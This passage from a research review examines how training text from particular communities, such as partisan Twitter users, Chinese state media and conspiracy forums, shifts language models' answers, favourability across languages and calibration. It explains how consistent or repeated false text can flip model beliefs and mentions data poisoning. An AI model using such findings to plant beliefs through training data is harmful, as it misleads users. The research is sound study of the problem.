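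A source's record may also change how much a model learns from that source later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported this result in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first published in 2023). They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked each alias to a name. Each statement began with a random six-character string that stood for its source. The corpus also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with statements from one source and never with statements from the other.

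The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions or answers. Afterward, the model answered questions better about the aliases that the reliable source had defined. It had learned to predict statements from both sources equally well, so this difference did not appear in its training loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from new text.

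A model can apparently also learn the errors of a source that is usually right. When the reliable source was correct for 95% of the aliases and the other source was wrong for 95%, the model learned false statements from the first more than true statements from the second. Each source's overall record influenced the model more than other training text, which contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones.

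The main effect was small. In the Pythia models, it became noticeable only at a billion parameters, and the person's name had to come last in the statement. In one control, the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, and the model did better with a source it had never seen than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, though the model did better with the reliable source when they combined the two stages of training. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with a new source than with a reliable one.

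The researchers also can't fully explain the main effect. They found that training on a statement from the reliable source pushed the model's parameters in a direction more like the one that would help it answer related questions, but they don't know why. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this result and Berglund and colleagues' result as inference to the best explanation, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that accounts for the pattern in the data.

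However, models don't always use what they know about a source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on false documents that carried clear signs of being false. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but the signs reduced belief only in the most egregious claims. Models also have trouble with conflicts inside a prompt. No model tested in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently favoured the more trustworthy of two sources, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes a bias towards claims that one source repeats.

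### Truthfulness as a learned persona

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn the reliability of groups of sources, not just individual ones. Accurate authors who write about different subjects may share features such as a formal style. A model could then group these authors into a "truthful persona" and use that persona to predict what one of them would write about a new subject.

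Two experiments with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, support this idea. In one, Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it read questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The classifier could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful before the model started writing it, with an F1 score of about 65%.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers that people judged truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%, even though the training questions were about unrelated facts. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 6.7%. Training on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

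The model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, which is better evidence that the effect of training carries over to other questions.

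To test whether clustering in the training data can produce a persona, Joshi and colleagues built two corpora of arithmetic by invented, named authors. Each operation had a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, two authors usually used the true meaning of all four operations and a third usually used the false one. In the other, each of these three authors used the true meaning for only two operations, with little overlap between them. Both corpora also contained four other authors who never used the fourth operation, so the model had to predict which meaning they would give it.

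One of these four authors usually used the true meaning of three of the four operations. In the first corpus, the model predicted that this author would also use the true meaning of the fourth. In the second, it predicted the false meaning, because the most similar author had used the fourth operation that way. In both cases the model had learned to treat similar authors alike, which led it to the true meaning only when the truthful authors formed a group.

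The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true, so the experiment shows that a model can recognise groups that are consistent across subjects, but not that it can tell which group is right. A model could recognise a false group just as well, and this one did correctly extend an untruthful author's behaviour to the fourth operation.

This kind of grouping could limit an echo chamber's influence to prompts that sound like its members. Classifiers trained on the arithmetic model's internal activity could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever author's name appeared. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one, which roughly fits the mixture formula for communities. But the authors' names made the groups easy to identify, while with web text a model has to infer the author from the writing.

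### When the model already knows the answer

Most of these experiments used claims that were new to the model, but *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested whether new text can change what a model already believes. The researchers continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 familiar facts. Some texts gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. They wrote both kinds in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia articles.

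| False texts in the new corpus | Answers that gave the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

The ranges cover models of different sizes. The paper's abstract says that more than 55% of answers flipped at every share of 50% or more, but its detailed results show this only at shares of 90% and 100%.

Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. If we assume 30% throughout and exclude those answers, the false claim accounts for about 10% of the rest when 10% of the texts are false, about 43% when half are false, and 79% to 91% when the share of false texts is highest. This rough estimate suggests that the models came close to reproducing the frequencies in the new corpus. Their earlier knowledge had little effect when the new text was mixed, though it may have preserved some correct answers when all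 or nearly all of the new text was false.

Models often kept their original answer through many updates and then switched abruptly. When every text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, but with the batch size and text length they report, it would be closer to a million. Well-known, concrete facts changed more than specialised ones, so a fact's popularity in the original corpus didn't protect it. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they were more likely to give an unclear reply than the false one.

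These results probably overstate how easily an echo chamber could change a model's beliefs, because the new corpus contained only texts about the 52 facts. In real continued pretraining, such texts would be a tiny part of the mixture. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that updates from more ordinary documents often failed to last. How often a person or place appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model would learn new facts about it. But even for frequent names, performance improved in the early passes through the documents and then declined. In one run of 100 passes, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the documents.

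Neither study shows how much false text it would take to change a belief during a full pretraining run. But Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the balance of text about a claim can matter more than how well known the true answer was beforehand.

### Does agreement inside a community count?

These experiments suggest several advantages for an echo chamber. A community that tells one consistent story avoids the small penalty that random errors suffered, and its members all repeat the same false answer instead of several different ones. If they are right about other subjects, a model may also learn to treat what they write as reliable, including the false claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could be poisoned by "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data such as conspiracy theories".

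None of the studies above tested this, however. In Krestnikov's corpora, the right and wrong solutions followed identical questions, so the model couldn't connect the false rule with any group of authors. On the web, a model can make that connection from a community's vocabulary, so a coherent falsehood that escapes filtering may still have little effect on answers to neutral questions.

The studies of trust have a different limitation. They varied how well a source agreed with the rest of the corpus, but members of an echo chamber get most of their support from one another. In each study, the text that built up a source's credibility didn't look like the source's own. Li and colleagues used biographies in a neutral style, Berglund and colleagues used descriptions without a named source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used questions and answers without a tag.

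If pretraining works like these experiments, many echo chambers could therefore lose credibility with a model by contradicting the rest of the web on most subjects. The Tartaria forum might lose credibility this way, while a group of otherwise accurate writers with one shared mistake might keep it. Joshi and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of clustering, but the authors in their experiments were alike only in which meanings they used, and none copied or responded to another.

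A change to Li and colleagues' experiment could separate the effect of agreement within a group from that of agreement by outsiders. Researchers would invent two styles, A and B, and give each biography in style A nine supporting texts, written in a neutral style in one corpus and in style A in another. Biographies of unrelated people would keep the total amount of text in each style the same. The researchers would then ask the model neutral questions about new people, each with one biography in style A and a contradictory one in style B. If the model favoured style A equally in both cases, agreement within a group would be as persuasive as agreement by outsiders. If it favoured style A only after neutral support, agreement within an echo chamber would not be enough to make a model favour that group's claims.

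## What happens when a model is trained on one community's text

Experiments with invented biographies and false algebra rules let researchers control every detail, but they leave out most of what makes a real community distinctive. For a more realistic test, researchers can continue an existing model's pretraining on text from one real group and compare its answers before and after. Unlike correlations between corpora and models' political stances, this can show that the added training changed the answers. But the group's share of the training text, how often its claims are repeated, and its vocabulary usually all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them was responsible.

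### Twitter, Reddit and the news

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, ran an early version of this test on American political parties. They selected one group of Twitter users who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and another group who followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 4.8 million tweets from each group.

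The two models continued the phrase "Dr. Fauci is a" differently. (Anthony Fauci was the US government's best-known adviser on COVID-19.) The Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, followed by "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%. The two parties' views were closer than the top words suggest. In a national survey from April 2020, their average ratings of Fauci were only about 8 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. The Republican model's top word alone also exaggerates what the model learned, because its probabilities for the three words were close together.

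Jiang and colleagues used the models to predict which party's voters gave higher ratings to each of 30 people and groups in that survey. The best version was right 97.3% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30. But measuring the sentiment of existing tweets that contained the person's surname or the group's name was right for 28, without using a language model to generate text. GPT-3, a larger model, was also right for 28 without any training on these tweets when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The mixture formula would predict the GPT-3 result, since the prompt names the group. Further training on one group's tweets makes the model give that group's answers by default.

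The models also copied heavily from their training data. In one test, after ten passes through that data, about two thirds of the tweets they generated were already in it. So their success is stronger evidence that a model can reproduce a community's opinions than that it can extend them to new subjects.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues compared six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and from news outlets. They continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on each corpus. They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores social and economic views from −10 to +10.

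Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The main exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Feng and colleagues report that RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Shifts in opposite directions must cancel out in the Reddit average, because the 6-point shift alone would otherwise bring the average across the three corpora to at least 2. More partisan text and more passes through it didn't push the scores to the extremes.

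A second experiment by Feng and colleagues came closer to measuring factual judgement. They trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions on the same labelled examples to recognise misinformation. The original model's accuracy, averaged over true and false items, was 88.8%. The partisan versions scored between 86.0% and 88.6%, and three of the four were significantly worse.

The partisan versions were also worse at catching misinformation from outlets that shared the leaning of their training text, such as CNN for the left-leaning models. For example, both right-leaning models accepted a text containing Donald Trump's 2016 claim that crime was reaching record levels, which the left-leaning models correctly rejected. The left-leaning models accepted a false item about Bernie Sanders and water prices, which the right-leaning models rejected. Training on one side's text had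 therefore affected the models' judgements about facts, and the effect persisted after further training on thousands of correctly labelled examples. But the models were classifying articles they were given, which is a different task from answering a question from memory.

### State-written text in a Chinese corpus

In a much larger study, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state media in a training corpus, trained a model on more of it, and then tested commercial chatbots for signs of the same influence.

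They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first had 530,694 articles that party-owned and commercial Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts between 2012 and 2022. The second had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated multilingual corpus.

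Their measure of overlap was cosine similarity. If a and b are the numbers of times each sequence of five words appears in two documents, then

similarity = sum of (a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

Two documents that each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them score 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted pairs scoring 0.2 or above as matches. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs and judged that at least 85% of those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

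By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or 3.1 million, matched state-coordinated text. The share was higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. A collection of Chinese Wikipedia articles, similar in size to the state-coordinated collection, matched only 0.13% of the corpus.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from government or news sites on the researchers' list, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. Removing all of those sites would still leave 88% of the matching documents in the corpus. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

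Most matches were not reprints of whole articles. Many were pages that combined several pieces of content, and they often shared only standard official phrases with the state's text. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, and some of these documents may not repeat its claims. But the two collections cover only part of what the state writes or controls, so the share of text it has influenced could be higher.

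Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models, whose training data is secret, had been trained on this text. They gave each model the first half of a 20-word phrase typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether it produced something close to the second half. The five models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show that the models believe what the phrases say.

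State-coordinated media also differs from an ordinary echo chamber because newspapers copy the scripts on government orders, and censorship removes much of the text that would contradict them. The Tartaria forum can't make the Park Service repeat its claims or take down text that contradicts them. If state text had no effect on a model, forum text probably wouldn't either, but an effect from state text could be much larger than any effect from a forum.

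### Three corpora and one model

To test for cause, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions of it, each with one of these corpora:

| Corpus | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles written from government scripts |
| Unscripted news | Other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length |
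| General web text | CulturaX documents with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media, matched by length |

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 examples and trained every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They also trained the original model on these instructions.

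The researchers then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three corpora raised this figure above 50%, scripted news the most.

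The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the size of the change. The original model and the version trained on general web text both answered yes. Both versions trained on news answered no. The one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The two news corpora had the same number of articles on broadly the same topics, and both came from state-controlled media, so the amount of Chinese political news can't easily explain the difference. The scripts may have praised the government more or repeated the same phrases more consistently. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary the wording of a claim while keeping its content fixed.

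The main results held when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and when they trained fewer parameters with LoRA. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, to check that the result didn't depend on comparing pairs. Training on scripted news again produced the most favourable answers. Training on it in simplified Chinese also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. It affected Korean answers less, and had some effect on English answers too.

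An anonymous referee objected that the experiment is unlike the training of commercial models, in which propaganda is a small part of the Chinese text and appears alongside neutral and critical documents. The objection is serious because the share of false text made a large difference in the experiments by Churina and colleagues. The state text also came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and later examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and describe it as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

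An even more important limit is that favourable answers aren't necessarily false. One question was whether a leader had done more good than harm, which has no agreed answer. Answers can also contain errors that have little to do with favourability. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the version trained on general web text described China's electoral system as multi-party, even though the researchers had removed state-coordinated text from its training data. That description is misleading at best, since the Communist Party holds power permanently.

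The researchers didn't measure the models' confidence either. A win rate of 80% means that GPT-4o preferred the new answer in 80% of pairs, however small the difference between the two answers. It isn't the probability that the trained model gives to a claim. The experiment shows that a few million tokens from one source can change what a model writes, but it doesn't test whether the model becomes too sure of what it writes.

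### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. This would be a version of the wording effect in which the question's language is the clue to its source.

Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which language each came from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what random guessing would produce.

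The researchers then used language models as judges, with a larger set of questions:

| Model | Answers about China that were more favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In each company's pair of models, the larger one showed the bigger difference. This fits the idea that better predictors respond more to clues about a text's origin, though two pairs are very little evidence and the models differed in other ways. The difference also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

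State control is only one possible cause. Chinese writers might describe their country more favourably than foreigners do even without pressure, and developers might train their assistants to handle politics differently in each language. Several models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, whose governments are on good terms with China's. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no consistent pattern. National pride wouldn't explain the results for Russia and North Korea, though ordinary Chinese opinion about those countries might.

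To look beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the answer in the national language was more likely to be the more favourable of the two. The pattern also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and mostly held with Chinese. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because Claude in particular tends to avoid judging them.

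This result is a correlation between countries, and countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways. For example, there may be less web text in their languages, so official sources make up more of it even without censorship. Countries with the most press freedom may also contribute to the pattern. In some of them, answers were less favourable in the national language than in English, which could reflect a critical domestic press.

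The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the country comparison with the newest models available when the paper came out. They report that the results held.

### Vaccine schedules

The study's supplement includes one test with factual answers. Waight and colleagues collected the official childhood vaccine schedules of 59 countries, covering 1,128 recommended doses. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

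Every model's most common answer was the age in the American schedule. Where both the United States and the country in question had a recommendation, the models gave the American age 65% to 78% of the time. Some of these answers were also right locally, because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even when the local recommendation was different, the models gave the American one 51% to 69% of the time.

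GPT-4o gave the local answer more often when few people outside the country spoke its language. For doses that the US recommends at a different age, the researchers estimate that the model gave the local age 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% for a country with 98%. So even when almost all of a language's speakers lived in one country, the model usually gave an answer that was wrong there.

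This example is closer to the volume effect than any result in the favourability tests. American health advice is probably far more common in training data than, say, Korean health advice, and it seems to have influenced answers to questions in other languages. Public health officials wrote the American schedule, and it is correct. A community's text can therefore lead a model to a wrong answer without containing a false statement, if the model applies it to people it wasn't written for.

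There are two reasons for caution. The questions didn't name a country, so the American answer was a poor guess about what the user wanted to know, not necessarily a false belief about the local schedule. If the questions had named South Korea, the model might have answered correctly. The comparison is also observational, because nobody retrained the model with a different amount of American text.

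A test of election information found a similar weakness in Spanish. Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that they and partners at the University of Pennsylvania asked AI models who could vote in the 2026 US election, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. A shortage of accurate local information in Spanish might explain the errors. Uncertainty about which country was meant can't explain them, because the questions were about particular places in the United States.

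### What post-training leaves in place

Developers train an assistant on far more than 6,706 instructions, and this later training could remove much of what a model learned from a community. In the Llama experiment, the scripted news still had a clear effect after instruction training in English. When Waight and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect became smaller but didn't disappear. Only the language had changed, so training in the language of the test questions may have been enough to weaken the influence of the state's text.

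Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared pretraining and finetuning more directly. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, running each combination three times with different random seeds. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate.

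For each bias, a model got a score between −1 and 1 for how much a loaded question changed its answer compared with a neutral one. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
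| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models built on the same pretrained model resembled one another more than models trained on the same instruction data did, though the groups overlapped a good deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained without LoRA.

Some biases appeared only after instruction training. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one version of the test, which used valid arguments, the two pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the new models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model. A base model that shows no sign of a community's influence might therefore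 still show that influence after a developer trains it to be an assistant.

Findings about cognitive biases may not apply to factual beliefs, though. A tendency to be swayed by framing could come from thousands of small features of a corpus, while a belief about who built a palace could depend on a few documents. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text alone caused the difference between them.

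General instruction data also contains few corrections of particular falsehoods, though developers can add as many as they like. But the reduction in common misconceptions that Kalai and colleagues mention may be limited to well-known claims, which developers are likely to think of. An assistant could then reject the Tartarian Empire but accept a lesser-known claim from the same forum. Even when the answer changes, the model's confidence in it may be unreliable, since post-training often damages calibration.

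A developer's country can make a difference too. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow Chinese regulations. DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, whether they were in Chinese or English. The company may have chosen different pretraining text, different post-training or both, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It does suggest that the influence of state media on American models is small compared with the influence a developer under state control can have on its own model.

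### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Two tests from 2026 found that chatbots usually don't repeat state media's false claims. We might expect them to do so often if state media strongly influenced models' factual beliefs.

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on how chatbots answered questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote the questions. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at not repeating falsehoods uncritically, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

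Greene and Shapiro ran a much larger test of Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. They used an automated system to write 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news reports, and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five leading models. The system checked whether each response repeated a Kremlin narrative, presented the Kremlin's view without correcting it, or cited a Kremlin-linked website.

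Fewer than 10% of the responses to questions about the Kremlin's narratives agreed with them, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. No model was best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier studies found higher rates mainly because they used too few questions and models.

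These results count against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which a model accepts any claim a community repeats often enough. Russian state media has repeated its claims about Ukraine for years, and the models still reject most of them. The results are less of a problem for the mixture formula, which predicts that a claim will have little influence when most of the relevant text contradicts it. Journalists and fact-checkers have written a great deal about Russian propaganda, so a model asked about one of its claims may produce the rebuttal as readily as the claim.

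The audits are also compatible with the findings on China, because the audits tested whether models repeat false stories, while the findings on China concern how favourable a model's answers are in each language. For example, a model might call a country's elections tightly controlled when asked in English, and describe them as a system led by the ruling party when asked in Chinese. A judge would probably find the Chinese answer more favourable, but neither answer repeats a false story. A model could show this difference on 84% of questions and still agree with propaganda on fewer than 10%.

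State media's omissions may also matter more than its fabrications. An audit that starts from known propaganda can find a model that repeats a false claim, but it will probably miss one that never mentions a scandal because censors had removed the reports. Huo's reporting also leaves a gap on less famous claims, because it covered stories that NewsGuard or journalists already knew to be false. Chatbots probably do best on these stories, since they can learn from or look up a published correction.

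### Learned beliefs and web search

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer and add text from the pages they find to the model's prompt. An audit of such a chatbot therefore tests the model and the search tool together. If the chatbot cites a Kremlin-linked site, the page may have come from the search tool, regardless of what was in the training data. A correct answer could also come from a fact-check that the tool found.

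Greene and Shapiro found that models sometimes cited the Pravda network, a group of websites with covert links to the Kremlin, but cited reliable news sources far more often. The Pravda citations are evidence about search, and we can infer little from them about what a model learned in training. Search may also explain the poor results Huo reports for AI summaries, since the summaries depend on search results. Another possible explanation is that the summaries come from smaller, cheaper models than the chatbots use.

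Asking each question twice, with search off and then on, would help to separate the two sources of error:

| False claim with search off | False claim with search on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model learned the claim, and search didn't correct it |
| Yes | No | The model learned the claim, and search corrected it |
| No | Yes | The claim came from pages that the search found |
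| No | No | Neither the model nor the search led to the claim |

Researchers would have to repeat each question several times, because a model's answers vary between attempts. For open models, they could also test the base version to see whether a correct answer with search off came from pretraining or from later corrections.

The two sources can also interact. A retrieved page becomes part of the model's prompt, so its wording as well as its claims can affect the answer. If someone asks about "old-world builders", the search tool may return pages from Tartarian sites, because those are the sites that use the phrase. The forum's vocabulary would then appear in both the question and the search results, which should strengthen the wording effect. Post-training may teach the model to distrust such pages, though *The SMeL Test* suggests that it won't do so reliably.

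How to correct a false claim also depends on whether it came from search or pretraining. If it came from search, the operator can block the site, and the answer may improve the same day. A belief from pretraining stays in the model's parameters until the developer retrains the model, and blocking the site would only stop the chatbot from citing it.

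## Whether confidence follows accuracy, popularity or source

A model can have a low overall calibration error but large errors within groups of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 90% of the first 800 right and 40% of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is then (720 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%, so its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is zero. But it is underconfident by 10 percentage points on the first group and overconfident by 40 on the second.

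If one community wrote most of the text about those 200 questions, the model could be far too sure of that community's claims and still get a perfect score. The Brier score is slightly better at detecting this. It is 0.16 here, and would fall to 0.12 if the model gave the first group 90% confidence and the second 40%. But a score of 0.16 doesn't show on which questions the model's confidence is wrong.

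### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated within a group of questions if its confidence matches its accuracy on that group at every level of confidence:

P(answer is right | confidence = p and question is in group g) = p

Multicalibration requires this, to within a small error, for every group in a large collection that the tester specifies in advance. The groups can overlap, so a question about the 1915 palaces might belong to one group for architecture and another for subjects that a single forum dominates. Overlaps matter because errors can cancel out. Take an invented model that answers 400 questions with 80% confidence, 100 in each of these four combinations:

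| Accuracy | One community dominates | Many communities contribute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Medicine | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model is calibrated on architecture questions, on medicine questions, on questions that one community dominates and on questions that no single community dominates, when each group is measured separately. But its confidence is off by 10 points in every combination of these topics and levels of dominance. A test would catch this only if it also measured combined groups, such as architecture questions that one community dominates.

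Using more groups leaves fewer questions in each, which makes the results noisier. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 40%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions and about 15 with ten. With hundreds of small groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance.

The tester also has to define the groups without using the correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A group containing only those wrong answers would show high confidence and no correct answers, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

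Good overall results can also hide errors that a model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.029 and 0.048. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and Claude got eight wrong. When the researchers asked each question three more times, DeepSeek repeated four of its errors every time and Claude repeated two. A measure based on agreement among samples would assign full confidence to those six errors. The test is tiny, but a model would probably also repeat a false claim it had learned from a community that stated it consistently.

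### Popular answers

Researchers have more often grouped answers by popularity, which is easier to measure than community. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. The models included GPT-3.5 and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured the popularity of a person or place by roughly how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both the question's subject and its answer. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

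When GPT-3.5 made an error, its answer was more popular than the correct one about 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of question. Ni and colleagues conclude that errors tend towards familiar names. Their median popularity figures for GPT-3.5's errors support this for two of the three types:

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-3.5's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
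| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

When GPT-3.5 named the wrong director, it typically named someone more obscure than the right one. When it got a player's birthplace wrong, it often repeated the same cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Guessing a big city may be sensible when the model knows nothing about a player, since more players come from big cities than from small towns, but its confidence should then be low.

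Confidence rose with the number of pages that mentioned the subject and the answer together, even among wrong answers. For films and songs, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after the researchers adjusted for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For birthplaces, they were close to zero. Across the three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the correlations were no weaker in larger models.

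Joint mentions are a useful clue to the truth, though they sometimes mislead, so a model isn't necessarily making a mistake when its confidence follows them. GPT-3.5's correct answers about films appeared with the film on a median of nine Wikipedia pages, compared with two for its wrong answers. For songs, the medians were 17 and 4.5.

To correct the models' confidence, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the original confidence and the popularity counts to predict whether an answer was right. The average calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. But the same network given only the original confidence reached 0.052, so ordinary recalibration accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The count of joint mentions mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. With that count, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one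 about 88% of the time, compared with 84% without it.

The study is correlational, as its authors say, and it uses Wikipedia in place of training data they couldn't see. Relying on Wikipedia is a serious limitation for studying echo chambers, because the counts would miss the repetition that the hypothesis concerns. Few Wikipedia pages are likely to connect the Tartarian Empire with the Panama-Pacific fair, for example, while a forum may contain thousands of posts that do.

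### A test built around popular wrong answers

A benchmark called PopMCQ varies popularity directly. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, took 12,210 questions from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each. They ranked the answers by Wikipedia page views and built several multiple-choice versions of every question, each with the correct answer and three wrong ones. In the baseline version, they chose the wrong answers at random. In the "popular trap", all three are more popular than the correct answer, and in the reverse version all three are less popular. (Where a question had too few obscure wrong answers for the reverse version, they used the baseline options.)

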